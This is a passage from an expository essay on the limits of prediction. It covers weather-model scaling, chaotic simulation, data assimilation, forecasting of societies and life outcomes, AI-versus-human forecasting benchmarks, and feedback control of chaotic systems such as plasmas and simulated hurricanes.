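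Subramanian, Nigmetov and colleagues (2026), in *On Neural Scaling Laws for Weather Emulation through Continual Training*, looked for the point at which the gains from more computing run out. They measured how accuracy improved over a thousandfold range of computing and used the trend to predict the accuracy of two larger training runs, one of which used about 37 times as much computing as the top of that range. In both runs, accuracy began to level off before it reached the predicted value. The likely reason is a shortage of data. More computing lets a model go through the same weather maps more often, but the ERA5 record contains only about 300,000 hourly maps for training, at a limited level of detail.

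Garg and colleagues found a related sign of a common limit when they ran ten AI models of very different designs from the same starting states. The models shared about half of their error variance after one day and about 60% after five days. A better design would probably not remove errors that ten different designs all make. But those errors could come from the shared starting states, the models' similar training data or unpredictability in the weather itself, and the comparison cannot separate these causes.

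### Following a chaotic path exactly

Computing achieves far more when the equations and the starting state are known exactly, because arithmetic error is then the only error left. For Lorenz's three equations of 1963, standard methods using ordinary 16-digit numbers follow the true path for only about 35 of the model's time units. In *On the mathematically reliable long-term simulation of chaotic solutions of Lorenz equation*, Liao and Wang (2013) reduced the error enough to follow it for 10,000.

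They kept 4,180 digits in every number and used a formula of order 3,500 to advance each step. The calculation took 1,200 processors a little over nine days. To check it, they repeated the run with 4,515 digits and a formula of order 3,600, and the two paths agreed. *Parallelizing multiple precision Taylor series method for integrating the Lorenz system* (2020) describes a later calculation that reached 7,000 time units with only 192 processor cores. These results support Lorenz's view, quoted in *Influence of round-off errors on the reliability of numerical simulations* (2017), that a calculation can converge on the true chaotic path over any finite time.

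The calculation loses about 0.4 of a decimal digit of precision per time unit, so following the path for 10,000 units requires about 4,000 digits. Following it twice as far takes twice as many steps, twice as many digits and a formula of twice the order, which by a rough count multiplies the work by 16 to 32. A computer a thousand times faster could therefore follow the path four to six times as far. But in the grid example, the same speedup would add only about 7.5 days to a weather forecast, however long the forecast already was.

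Liao and Wang could supply 4,000 correct digits because they chose the starting numbers themselves. No real fluid has a temperature defined that precisely. Liao and Wang calculated that the random motion of molecules makes even the average temperature of a cube of air ten kilometres on a side fluctuate by about one part in 10¹⁹. When they changed one of their starting numbers by 10⁻²⁰, the path separated from the original after about 51 time units. The other 9,949 units of the original path solve the equations correctly, but they could not predict the behaviour of any physical system with noise of that size.

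### Estimating the present state

Forecasters start with far fewer than 4,000 digits of precision. They use around ten million observations a day, according to Bauer and colleagues, while a global model calculates the weather at about half a billion points. Data assimilation fills the gaps by combining observations with a model to estimate the current state. It starts with a first guess, usually a forecast made a few hours earlier, and corrects it towards the new observations, giving more weight to the more reliable ones.

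For a single number, the rule is simple. If the first guess has an error variance B (the average squared error) and an independent observation has an error variance R, the best weighted average of the two has a variance A given by

1/A = 1/B + 1/R.

If a first guess and a thermometer are each typically wrong by 1°C, combining them gives an estimate that is typically wrong by 0.71°C. The first guess contains information from all earlier observations, including those made upwind, so it can be accurate even where nobody has taken a measurement.

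In 1997 ECMWF introduced a method that also accounts for when each observation was made. It searches for the starting state whose forecast best fits all the observations over a period of several hours. By 2015 this took around 100 passes through a 12-hour period. Satellites measure radiation, not temperature or humidity, so the program calculates what each instrument would have measured if the model's atmosphere were correct, and compares that with the actual measurement. It made about ten million of these comparisons.

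Such calculations extract more information from measurements that forecasters already have. In the 1980s, forecasts were much worse for the Southern Hemisphere, which has few weather stations, than for the Northern Hemisphere. The gap had almost closed soon after 1999, and Bauer and colleagues credit better use of satellite data. In 2015, each forecast used only 5% to 10% of the available satellite data, but that part held most of the useful information.

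Computing cannot keep improving the estimate forever, because old observations lose their value as errors grow. Suppose that an error grows by a factor g between one update and the next. The variance of the new first guess is then g²A. Once growth and correction balance,

1/A = 1/(g²A) + 1/R, so A = R(1 − 1/g²).

If errors double every 1.5 days and new observations are added every 12 hours, g is 1.26 and A is 0.37R. The typical error is then 61% of the error in a single round of observations, so using all the earlier rounds as well as the newest one reduces the error by only 39%.

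If errors in some direction shrink or stay the same size, old observations remain useful and the remaining error falls towards zero. The errors left after many updates therefore lie mostly in the growing directions, which harm a forecast most. More observations would improve the forecast in this example, but a faster computer would not, because the formula already assumes a perfect model and the best possible weighting. A hundred times as many independent observations of the same quality would cut the typical error to a tenth, which would extend the forecast by about five days at this doubling time.

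### Which observations matter most

Some measurements improve a forecast far more than others. If two errors start at the same size, and every 1.5 days one doubles while the other halves, the first will be 256 times as large as the second after six days. An instrument that reduces the first error therefore improves the forecast much more than one that reduces the second.

Extra computing can improve a forecast indirectly by showing where to measure. Targeted observation means measuring the places where an error would most harm a particular forecast. The best-known example is the use of aircraft to drop instruments into and around hurricanes. To choose the places, forecasters calculate how a small change in each part of the starting state would alter the later weather. Physical models need a special program for this, which takes a lot of work to write and maintain. With neural networks, forecasters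 can get the same information using the method that trains them, and Beucler and colleagues report that this takes much less computing in studies of extreme weather.

Bauer and colleagues traced the error in a poor six-day forecast for Europe in February 2014 back along the path of an atmospheric wave to the tropical East Pacific, where wind observations were scarce. When they reran the forecast with the weather in that region held close to what later analyses showed, about half of the error over Europe disappeared.

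Extra instruments in the Pacific would probably have helped less than the rerun did. The rerun corrected the region throughout the forecast, not just at the start, so it also removed errors the model would have made there later. Bauer and colleagues had also picked the region after seeing where the forecast failed. Still, the example fits their wider point that forecasters lacked some basic measurements, such as direct measurements of high-level winds. Forecasters needed these mainly in the tropics, which cover about half of the Earth.

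### How measurement and computing limit each other

Errors in the starting state and errors in the model combine in a fairly simple way. ECMWF (2014) describes the average forecast error E with the equation

dE/dt = (aE + S)(1 − E/E∞),

where a is the rate at which errors grow, S is the error that the model keeps adding and E∞ is the level at which errors stop growing. While E is far below that level, the second bracket is close to 1, and the solution is

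E + S/a = (E₀ + S/a) e^(at),

where E₀ is the initial error. A faulty model therefore has much the same effect as an extra initial error of size S/a, and a forecaster can simply add the two.

Suppose that a forecast becomes useless when its error reaches 1 and that errors double every 1.5 days. The measurements contribute an initial error of 0.01. The limits of the computer, such as a coarse grid, contribute the equivalent of another 0.01. (Faults that no amount of computing could correct are left out.) The horizon formula then gives these forecast lengths:

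| Measurement error | Computing error | Length of forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 8.47 days |
| 0.01 | 0.001 | 9.76 days |
| 0.01 | 0 | 9.97 days |
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 13.45 days |
| 0.001 | 0 | 14.95 days |

Cutting the computing error to a tenth adds 1.3 days. Removing the rest, which would take an infinitely powerful computer, adds only another 0.2 days, because nearly all the remaining error comes from the measurements. If the measurements now become ten times more accurate while the computing error stays at 0.001, the forecast gains 3.7 days. Further computing could then add up to 1.5 days again.

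If the measurements had improved first, they would have added 1.3 days and the computing 3.7. The total is five days in either order, but each share depends on which improved first, so there is no single correct way to divide it between them.

Privé and Errico (2013), in *The role of model and initial condition error in numerical weather forecasting*, tested this kind of interaction with realistic weather models. They treated a long run of ECMWF's model as the true weather, generated artificial observations from it and used those observations to make forecasts with a NASA model. In a second set of experiments, the NASA model produced both the true weather and the forecasts, so there was no model error.

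Removing the errors added to the observations extended the perfect model's forecasts by about 12 hours, and the gain lasted through the five days of the experiment. The same improvement made very little difference to the imperfect model's forecasts after the first day.

Privé and Errico also gave the imperfect model a nearly ideal network, with error-free soundings at every other grid point across the globe. Outside the tropics, this cut the error in the starting state by 50% to 60%. Forecasts there gained only about one day, although halving the error should have added one doubling time, or 2.0 to 2.8 days. Errors grew very quickly in the first day or so, which erased much of the benefit. This rapid early growth did not appear when the researchers used the same network with the perfect model, so model error was its main cause. The network helped more in the tropics, where it extended forecasts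 by two to three days.

These results come from a single simulated July and from models that forecasters have since improved, so the balance may be different now. Better observations would improve forecasts more if the model were more accurate.

In *Factors influencing skill improvements in the ECMWF forecasting system*, Källén and Magnusson (2013) also concluded that most of the improvement in ECMWF's forecasts over 30 years came from better models. They found that better starting states made a large contribution around 2000 and that additional observations mattered less. To isolate the effect of observations, they used a set of past forecasts in which only the number of observations had changed. Their comparison covered only the satellite era and the middle of the lower atmosphere outside the tropics, so it left out both the arrival of satellites and the region where Privé and Errico's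 ideal network helped most.

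## Whether societies and people have a prediction limit

Nobody can run a twin experiment on a country, because there are no agreed equations for how a country behaves. Economists and political scientists build models, but they disagree even about which variables to include. A model of a society may have a Lyapunov exponent, but it is doubtful that the society itself has one.

In principle, researchers could estimate the exponent from records alone, by finding past moments that were nearly alike and measuring how quickly the events that followed diverged. Lorenz's 1963 argument guarantees such moments only for a system that stays within fixed bounds, and societies keep acquiring new technologies, laws and institutions. The records are also short. In 1992 the mathematical physicists Jean-Pierre Eckmann and David Ruelle argued that estimating the exponents of a system whose motion fills D dimensions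 takes very roughly 10^D observations. Eighty years of quarterly economic figures make 320 observations, enough for about two and a half dimensions. Five dimensions would take 100,000 quarters, or 25,000 years, and the economy would have to work the same way throughout.

Forecasts of a society can still have a predictability horizon, which is how far ahead they beat predictions based on past statistics. Researchers can measure this horizon without knowing why the forecasts fail beyond it. But what would extend it depends on why they fail, and chaos is only one possible reason.

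| Cause of failure | Example | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Chaos | One driver brakes, and the delay spreads through heavy traffic | A more accurate starting state, with logarithmic returns |
| Chance events | A parent dies suddenly | Updating the forecast afterwards |
| Missing data | A neighbour gets a child to school, and no survey asks about it | More or better questions |
| Reaction to the forecast | Savers hear that a bank may fail and withdraw their money | Allowing for the reaction, or keeping the forecast private |

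Whether an event counts as chaos or chance depends on what the forecaster includes in the system. A fatal road accident may result from a chaotic chain of delays, but to someone predicting a family's future, it counts as chance because it comes from outside the system.

A public forecast can be correct even when people react to it. Suppose a health agency announces a probability p of a serious outbreak, people take precautions, and the true probability becomes R(p). The announcement is correct if p = R(p). In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that such a value exists whenever R has no sudden jumps. If R(p) = 0.8 − 0.6p, announcing 80% lowers the true probability to 32%, but announcing 50% is correct. If people instead ignore every warning below 50% and all take shelter at 50% or above, there may be no correct number to announce. The agency could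 still know privately that the outbreak has an 80% chance if it announces nothing.

### Chaos in games, traffic and markets

People adapt to one another, and adaptation can produce chaos without any outside shock. In 2002 Yuzuru Sato, Eizo Akiyama and Doyne Farmer simulated two players learning rock–paper–scissors, who gradually came to favor the moves that had worked. Game theory's solution is to play each move a third of the time. When one player's gain exactly equaled the other's loss, the players might never settle on this solution, and how often they played each move could vary chaotically.

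Tobias Galla and Farmer extended this in 2013 to randomly generated games with many possible moves. Depending on the game and on how quickly players forgot the past, learning settled on a single outcome, settled on one of many possible outcomes, or never settled. When it never settled, play could be chaotic in so many dimensions that it was effectively random. The simulated players followed a fixed learning rule, whereas real people can change theirs, so these results show that social chaos is possible but not how common it is.

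According to AI Impacts, the clearest real case of chaos is road traffic, which behaves like a fluid and can flow at a chaotically varying rate. The evidence from economics is weaker. William Brock and Chera Sayers tested American business-cycle data in 1988 and found good evidence of nonlinearity, meaning that effects were not proportional to their causes, but only weak evidence of chaos. By Eckmann and Ruelle's estimate, records of that length could reveal only very simple chaos. In such short records, chaos with many dimensions would look like noise.

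AI Impacts is sceptical of reported chaos in financial markets for the same reason, and adds that markets are probably better understood as "anti-inductive". If someone finds a pattern in prices, traders make money from it until it disappears. A more powerful computer might find such patterns sooner, but trading on them would still make them disappear.

### Eight charts from the same songs

Social scientists can't rerun history, but Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts came close in their Music Lab experiment of 2006. More than 14,000 visitors to a website could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Some saw only the names of the songs and bands. The rest also saw how often earlier visitors had downloaded each song, and the site assigned each of them to one of eight separate "worlds", each with its own download counts that started from zero.

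In the worlds with visible download counts, popular songs became more popular than they did when people chose alone, and different songs succeeded in different worlds. The songs that people choosing alone judged best rarely did badly, and those they judged worst rarely did well. The other songs could finish almost anywhere. One song that ranked 26th of 48 among people choosing alone came first in one world and 40th in another. Showing the counts had a stronger effect when the site listed songs in order of downloads.

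Even a forecaster who knew the songs and the average visitor's tastes perfectly could not have predicted the middle of those charts. This is good evidence that social influence amplifies small differences, but it doesn't show chaos, because each world had different visitors, so chance kept adding differences throughout. Early luck may also become a lasting lead, which would make a chart easier to predict as time passes, whereas forecasts of a chaotic system from a given start only get worse.

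In 2016 Travis Martin and colleagues, including Watts, tried to predict how widely posts on Twitter would spread. They had data on the posts, the people who wrote them and how far those people's earlier posts had spread. Their best models explained less than half of the variation, and relied mostly on past success. They then simulated posts spreading through an artificial network, where they could know everything about each post and each link. Near-perfect prediction was possible only if all posts were of almost equal quality and the forecaster knew that quality exactly. Small departures from either condition greatly reduced the best possible accuracy. They concluded that their models had come close to the realistic limit. However, the researchers built some of this limit into the simulation by having users decide partly at random whether to share a post.

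### Why children's lives are hard to predict

The Fragile Families Challenge, which Salganik and colleagues published in 2020, used a survey that had followed more than 4,000 American families since a child's birth around 2000. *Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025) describes how 160 teams received data from birth to age 9 and tried to predict six outcomes at age 15: the child's grades, the child's perseverance, the household's material hardship, and whether the family had been evicted, the main caregiver had lost a job, or the caregiver had taken job training.

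The organisers scored predictions by R², which is 1 for perfect prediction and 0 for predicting the average for everyone. The best score for grades was 0.19, which means the typical error was only about 10% smaller than the error from predicting the average for every child. The best entries did only modestly better than a regression with four variables that an expert had picked.

A forecast of a rare outcome can be useful even if its R² is low. *The InterModel Vigorish*, a paper on measuring predictions of yes-or-no outcomes, reports training-data rates of 21% for layoffs, 23% for job training and 6% for evictions, and notes that these differences make the R² scores hard to compare. Suppose a model could identify a tenth of all families as having a 30% risk of eviction, with the rest at 3.3%. The model would be useful to a housing charity, even though its R² would be only 0.11.

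Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, investigated where the errors in grades came from. They divided the average squared error into two parts:

prediction error = irreducible error + learning error.

Irreducible error is the spread of outcomes among people who look identical in the data. Learning error is the gap between the model's prediction and the true average for those people. A better algorithm or a larger sample can reduce learning error, but only different data can reduce irreducible error. That error is therefore irreducible only for a particular set of questions and a particular date, and a better survey might reduce it.

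The team interviewed 73 people in 40 of the families, many of them chosen because the winning model had been badly wrong about the child. The father of a girl they call Bella died after the last survey used for the predictions. Her mother became depressed, and Bella eventually dropped out of school. The model predicted that Charles would average 3.15 on a four-point scale, but he reported 1.75 after a term of online school in the basement, where he often played video games. Lola did much better than predicted. When she was young, an elderly neighbour had got her ready for school each morning, which nobody had recorded. Hennessey had said in the survey that she was "not very close" to her mother, but this was the lowest answer available and didn't show that their relationship included physical fights.

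These are cases of chance events, missing data and coarse measurement, and none looks much like chaos. A father's death is a large shock, and Charles's grades recovered once his mother moved him back upstairs. But interviews may miss chaos, because people remember big events and not the small ones that led to them.

More data would help less than it seems. The interviews produced no short list of extra questions that would have fixed the predictions, and adding many questions makes learning harder. The survey supplied 12,942 features for only 2,121 training cases. Even if an expert cut these features to 1,000 and allowed only pairs of them to interact, a model would have 500,500 numbers to estimate. Lundberg and colleagues expect low predictability to be normal for such tasks, except when the horizon is very short or an earlier value of the same outcome predicts the later one well.

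A much larger test gave similar results in October 2026. Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset*, used the same survey to predict 484 outcomes, training up to 15,160 models for each. The median R² was 0.03, and for 31% of outcomes the chosen model was no better than predicting the average. Some outcomes were far more predictable, with an R² of 0.63 for whether the child's caregiver was married to the other biological parent, 0.62 for the child's height and 0.53 for household income.

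Even there, elaborate models added little. For the median outcome, all those models raised R² by 0.01 over a regression on one automatically chosen feature. In the most predictable tenth of outcomes, the median gain was 0.06. For height, the winning models beat the one-feature regression by about 0.3 in R², but a regression using the child's sex and height percentile at age 9 nearly matched them.

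For this dataset, computing was cheap but almost useless past the first step. That might change with newer methods, which were not tested, or with government registers that cover millions of people. But Cantrell and colleagues cite a 2026 comparison by Sivak and colleagues in which a small survey that asked people whether they intended to have children predicted births and adoptions better than a large register did.

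### Epidemics and unknown growth rates

Epidemic forecasts can go wrong exponentially without any chaos. Early in an outbreak, the number of infections grows roughly as e^(rt). If the true growth rate r is 0.20 per day and the forecaster uses 0.22, the forecast is too high by a factor of 1.8 after 30 days and 3.3 after 60. Here the fault is in a fixed number that the forecaster doesn't know. If the forecast becomes useless when it is wrong by a factor F, and the error in the growth rate is δr, it lasts for

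T = ln F / δr.

Cutting the error in an epidemic's growth rate, r, to a tenth makes the forecast last ten times as long, whereas cutting the error in a chaotic system's starting conditions by the same factor adds only a fixed number of days. But r changes when people hear that cases are rising and stay at home, when governments close schools, or if the virus mutates.

In 2022, Estee Cramer and colleagues compared forecasts of American COVID-19 deaths from 27 models. About two-thirds of the models beat a simple baseline built from recent figures. Errors 20 weeks ahead were three to five times as large as errors one week ahead. A forecast that combined the models was the most consistently accurate, as combined forecasts often are for the weather.

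### Why much of what people do is predictable

Individual brains are a more natural place to look for chaos than societies, because they obey physical laws that experimenters can probe. AI Impacts finds both chaotic and regular behaviour at nearly every scale of the nervous system, often in the same tissue. The equations that Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley fitted to the squid's giant nerve fibre can produce steady, periodic or chaotic firing, and experiments on the fibre show similar behaviour. Linking chaotic neurons into a network can remove the chaos or add to it.

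A small change in how fast a light flashes can switch the eye's response from periodic to chaotic. Below nine flashes a second, the retina responds to every flash in the same way. Above nine, every other response differs, and above twelve the pattern repeats only every four flashes. Above fifteen, the response is chaotic, and people say that the light flickers. In the part of a rabbit's brain that handles smell, activity is normally chaotic but becomes periodic when the rabbit meets a smell it has learned.

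A brain may therefore contain a good deal of chaos that never affects behaviour, provided that some level between molecules and actions is regular. People also correct for disruptions. Someone who misses a train takes the next one and is at work by ten, because they want to keep the job and their colleagues expect them. The exact second at which they will scratch their nose on the platform is harder to predict.

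The survey results loosely fit this picture. Outcomes that concerned only a parent had a median R² of 0.11, compared with 0.02 for those that concerned only the teenager, perhaps because adults' lives have settled. Scores that combined several answers were also easier to predict than single answers, as Cantrell and colleagues expected, because the quirks of each answer partly cancel out. Forecasts of habits, averages and long-standing commitments will be much more accurate than forecasts of particular moments.

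### AI against expert forecasters

In an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect that AI will not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the humans work in teams with simple automated tools. They argue that such events have a high irreducible error and that people are already close to it. Unlike Lundberg and colleagues, they use "irreducible error" to mean randomness in the events themselves.

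When the essay appeared, AI was well behind. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, compares a team of the best AI forecasting programs, or bots, with a team of professional forecasters on the same questions. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the bots' average score per question relative to the professionals, with zero meaning a tie:

| Season | Bot team's score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
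| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer gap is far too small to count as a lead (p = 0.935). The margin of error, roughly calculated from that figure, is about six points either way, so either team could be somewhat better. The best individuals are still human. When Wilson ranked people and bots individually, professionals took the top four places and six of the top ten, down from nine of the top ten the season before.

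ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI with superforecasters, people with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments. It uses the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and what happened (1 or 0), so lower is better. The institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* found that superforecasters led by 0.017, equal to about a year of AI progress, and projected parity for November 2026. That July, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, and that Cassi's ranked above them on questions taken from prediction platforms.

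*AIA Forecaster* (2025) had already reported parity on the same benchmark in November 2025. *AI forecasting in 2026* advises against trusting claims that rest on questions already resolved, because the answer can leak into the material a model searches.

The July result also has weaknesses. The superforecasters made their forecasts in 2024, and the institute had to extrapolate to compare them with new systems on different questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that those forecasters worked largely alone, although teams do better, and rarely updated their forecasts. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but these complaints are fair. *Not So Fast* also cites Metaculus, whose professionals it describes as leading "by a large margin", but this argument no longer holds after the 2026 seasons.

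It also suggests that AI systems may copy prediction markets. Forecasts from GPT-4.5, an older model, correlated 0.994 with the market prices in its instructions. *The copier line* (Dominus, 2026) checked all 527 forecasters that ForecastBench had tested by August, including the superforecasters, and found none that reliably beat the price it received. Prices might be hard to beat because they are near the limit of what anyone can know, or only because they already combine what many people know. Good Judgment says that its forecasters have consistently beaten markets on American interest-rate decisions. If so, market prices are not the limit, at least for those decisions.

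In open competition, AI has done better still. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026) reported in September that an AI had won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. In August, when bots held five of the top ten places, De Neufville wrote in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that such results are more like exhibition matches than strict tests. De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company, and a year earlier he had written that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters. He attributes their progress largely to speed. In half an hour, a model can do research that would take him a week, such as reading Ethiopian election results in Amharic.

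Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction has held so far, because the bots have matched the professionals without meaningfully outperforming them. The evidence for their explanation, a ceiling just above human level, is weaker. Two seasons with a gap near zero would fit AI catching up and then stopping, but they would fit equally well if AI were still improving and happened to be passing the professionals in 2026. The prediction would be wrong if the bot team won by six or more points for several seasons, mainly on political questions. Narayanan and Kapoor do say it is unclear how much to allow for minor human failings such as poor calibration (stated probabilities that don't match how often things happen). The test is also getting harder to run, because top human forecasters now use AI for research.

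Equal scores on ordinary questions don't show equal skill at other kinds of forecast. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that about a year earlier, AI did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash. The Forecasting Research Institute is using *Freeciv*, a computer game about building civilisations, to study cause and effect. Researchers can run a twin experiment on an artificial society by reloading a saved game, changing one thing and playing on.

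Alexander says that top human and AI forecasters have also underestimated AI progress every year. In summer 2026 they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous open problems in mathematics, within the year, and AI has since solved one. Both kinds of forecaster rely heavily on past frequencies, which are a poor guide when the rules are changing.

### Accuracy further ahead

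Forecasts of world events, like those of epidemics, become less accurate the further ahead they reach. In *Superforecasting*, Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner report that the accuracy of the experts in Tetlock's earlier study fell towards chance for forecasts about five years ahead. They also report that superforecasters looking 300 days ahead were more accurate than ordinary forecasters looking 100 days ahead. The ordinary forecasters had therefore reached a practical limit well short of any intrinsic limit on prediction.

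Forecasts would become less accurate at longer lead times whether or not there were a limit, because news keeps arriving as the date approaches. Better evidence of a limit would be a lead time beyond which more skilful forecasters do no better than less skilful ones. If AI beat experts at one month, but neither could beat forecasts based on past frequencies at two years, even with much more research and computing, a limit somewhere between the two would be plausible for those questions.

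The forecasting contests of 2026 provide little evidence about whether societies and people have a prediction limit. Metaculus's questions for bots and professionals are all short-term, as Good Judgment points out, and ForecastBench can rank a system about 50 days after it enters. Nobody can score a five-year forecast made in December 2026 until December 2031.

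## Controlling a chaotic system instead of forecasting it

Someone who can push a chaotic system can choose where it should go and correct it whenever it strays, instead of forecasting where it would go on its own. The mathematician John von Neumann, who started the project behind the first computer weather forecasts, hoped to control the atmosphere this way.

Writers often sum up John von Neumann's hope as "All stable processes we shall predict. All unstable processes we shall control," a line that now appears in arguments about AI. Today in Science History's *Unstable Quotes* traces it to the physicist Freeman Dyson's book *Infinite in All Directions*, where Dyson recalls a talk von Neumann gave at Princeton around 1950. The words are Dyson's description of the idea, not a quotation from von Neumann. In Dyson's account, computers would find the unstable regions of the atmosphere, and aircraft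 carrying smoke generators would slightly warm or cool the air there to move each region in the desired direction.

Von Neumann's 1955 essay *Can We Survive Technology?* is a better source for his views. He expected people to begin altering weather and climate within a few decades, and thought that hurricanes "might be corrected or at least depressed". Most of his examples were large projects, such as spreading dark material over ice fields to melt them. He thought the main difficulty would be predicting the effects in detail, and that scientists were close to overcoming it.

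Dyson later thought that chaos had defeated the plan, because a small push usually moves a chaotic system onto another path that is just as unpredictable. That is a good objection to a single push, but anyone who can measure the result and push again can take advantage of the chaos, because a push grows as fast as an error does. If small differences double every 1.5 days, changing the wind by 0.1 metres per second makes a difference of about 10 metres per second ten days later, whereas in a stable system the change would fade.

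### Holding an unstable orbit

*Controlling Chaos* (Ott, Grebogi and Yorke, 1990) gave a general method for controlling chaotic systems. A chaotic system typically has infinitely many periodic orbits, which are paths that repeat exactly. These orbits are unstable, so the system passes close to them but never stays.

An experimenter can control the system without knowing its equations. The experimenter records the system's behaviour, finds some of these orbits in the record and picks the most useful one. Further measurements show how fast the system leaves that orbit and how it responds to a slight change in an adjustable setting, such as a voltage. The experimenter then waits until the system comes close to the chosen orbit and changes the setting just enough to send it back towards the orbit. After each cycle, the experimenter measures again and makes another small change.

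The logistic map, a simple rule that biologists have used as a rough model of animal populations, shows the arithmetic. Each value x gives the next one by

next x = r x (1 − x).

With r = 3.9, x wanders chaotically between about 0.1 and 0.98. One value, 1 − 1/r or about 0.744, leads back to itself, so it is a periodic orbit of the simplest kind. The slope of the rule there is 2 − r = −1.9. A small deviation ε from 0.744 therefore almost doubles at each step and switches sides. Changing r by a small amount δr shifts the next value by x(1 − x)δr, or about 0.19 δr, so

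next deviation ≈ −1.9 ε + 0.19 δr.

This is zero when δr is about 10ε. If x is 0.01 too high, raising r by about 0.1 for one step cancels most of the deviation. About −0.0009 remains because the formula is approximate. Lowering r by 0.009 at the next step reduces the deviation to less than 0.00001. Without correction, the original deviation would have grown to 0.27 in five steps.

If r can change by no more than 0.1, control can begin only when x comes within 0.01 of the target. A number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 at each step would come that close about once in 50 steps. A tighter limit on the changes makes the wait longer. For the two-variable system that Ott and colleagues used as their test, their formula implies that a limit one-tenth as large makes the average wait about 15 times as long.

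The method still works with random noise if the pushes can correct for it. In simulations, a rare large kick of noise threw the system off the orbit, and it wandered until it came close to it again. This happened less often when there was less noise.

Ott and colleagues saw chaos as an advantage to an engineer, because small pushes can hold a chaotic system on any of many different orbits but can change a regular system only slightly. Later in 1990, experimenters used the method on a chaotically bending magnetic ribbon. They held it in a motion that repeated every cycle or every two cycles, and switched between the two at will.

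### The information that control needs

The pushes can be tiny, but the controller has to keep measuring the system. In the early 2000s several control theorists, including Girish Nair, Robin Evans, Sekhar Tatikonda and Sanjoy Mitter, worked out the minimum rate at which it needs information from those measurements, a result they called the data-rate theorem.

Suppose the deviation in the logistic map is known only to lie in a narrow interval of width w. One step stretches the interval to 1.9w. A push from the controller shifts the whole interval without narrowing it, so only a measurement can reduce the uncertainty. A measurement that supplies R bits can distinguish 2^R parts of the interval, which leaves a width of 1.9w/2^R. The interval shrinks only if 2^R exceeds 1.9, so R must be greater than log₂ 1.9, or about 0.93 bits per step.

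The theorem extends this to any linear system, meaning one in which effects are proportional to causes. If aᵢ are the factors by which deviations grow at each step in different directions, a controller can stabilise the system only if it receives

R > sum of log₂ |aᵢ|, over every |aᵢ| greater than 1.

The theorem places no limit on the controller's computing power, so a faster computer cannot lower the required rate.

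This sum has the same form as the entropy rate of a chaotic system, but the two can differ because the entropy rate is an average over all the states the system visits, while the theorem concerns behaviour near the target. Without control, the logistic map at r = 3.9 has an entropy rate of about 0.7 bits per step, so holding it at 0.744 takes slightly more information than tracking its uncontrolled motion.

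The advantage of control is that the bits can arrive as they are needed. Forecasting the free-running map 100 steps ahead would require about 70 extra bits at the start, or 21 more correct decimal digits than the forecast itself has to contain. A controller could manage with one yes-or-no answer per step, since one bit is more than the 0.93 needed. Fast feedback can therefore replace a long forecast, but the controller still has to measure the system.

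One bit per step is barely enough, however. If outside disturbances add an uncertainty of d at each step, the uncertainty just before each measurement settles at 20d with one bit per step and at 1.9d with two bits.

### Pendulums and plasmas

Some unstable systems need no measurement at all. A pendulum standing upright on its pivot normally falls over, but it stays up if the pivot vibrates up and down fast enough. For a small weight on a light rod of length L, the condition is

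a²ω² > 2gL,

where a is the size of the vibration, ω is its frequency in radians per second and g is the acceleration due to gravity. A 20-centimetre pendulum whose pivot moves one centimetre either side of its middle position needs about 32 vibrations a second. Vibration can also hold up a double pendulum, which moves chaotically when it swings freely.

This is consistent with the data-rate theorem, because the vibration changes the system so that small deviations from upright no longer grow, and the required number of bits falls to zero. Engineers who can redesign a system in this way need neither a forecast nor feedback.

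Fusion researchers use feedback to control unstable plasma. A tokamak uses magnetic fields to hold a ring of this extremely hot gas away from the walls of its chamber. Stretching the plasma vertically improves its performance but makes its position unstable, so a slight drift up or down grows until the plasma hits the wall. Sensors detect the drift, and magnetic coils push the plasma back. In 2022 Google DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center used a neural network to control the coils on a tokamak in Lausanne. The network adjusted 19 coils 10,000 times a second.

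The network controlled the plasma's position, shape and current without tracking the turbulent eddies inside, which continued to carry heat outwards. A controller can control a few large features while the small ones remain unpredictable, as long as its sensors and coils act faster than the large features drift.

### Steering simulated weather

In 2002 the meteorologist Ross Hoffman proposed controlling the world's weather. *Using 4D-Var to Minimize Property Damage in an MM5-Simulated Hurricane*, by Hoffman, Henderson and Leidner, describes his plan as "a series of small, precisely calculated perturbations". He expected that smaller perturbations would be enough as observations and forecasts improved.

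Hoffman, Grassotti and colleagues tested part of the plan in *Controlling the Evolution of a Simulated Hurricane through Optimal Perturbations*. They took a standard method of data assimilation, which normally fits a starting state to observations, and used it to look for a small change to the starting state that would reduce wind damage about six hours later.

They tried it on simulations of Hurricanes Iniki and Andrew, both from 1992. For Iniki, changing only the starting temperatures reduced the winds at six hours to around 25 metres per second, the speed at which damage began in their model. For Andrew, they aimed to reduce damage throughout hours four to six, and the storm weakened during that period. Strong winds soon returned in both cases. The changes to Andrew still worked in a simulation with a grid three times finer, so their effect did not depend entirely on the faults of the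 coarser simulation.

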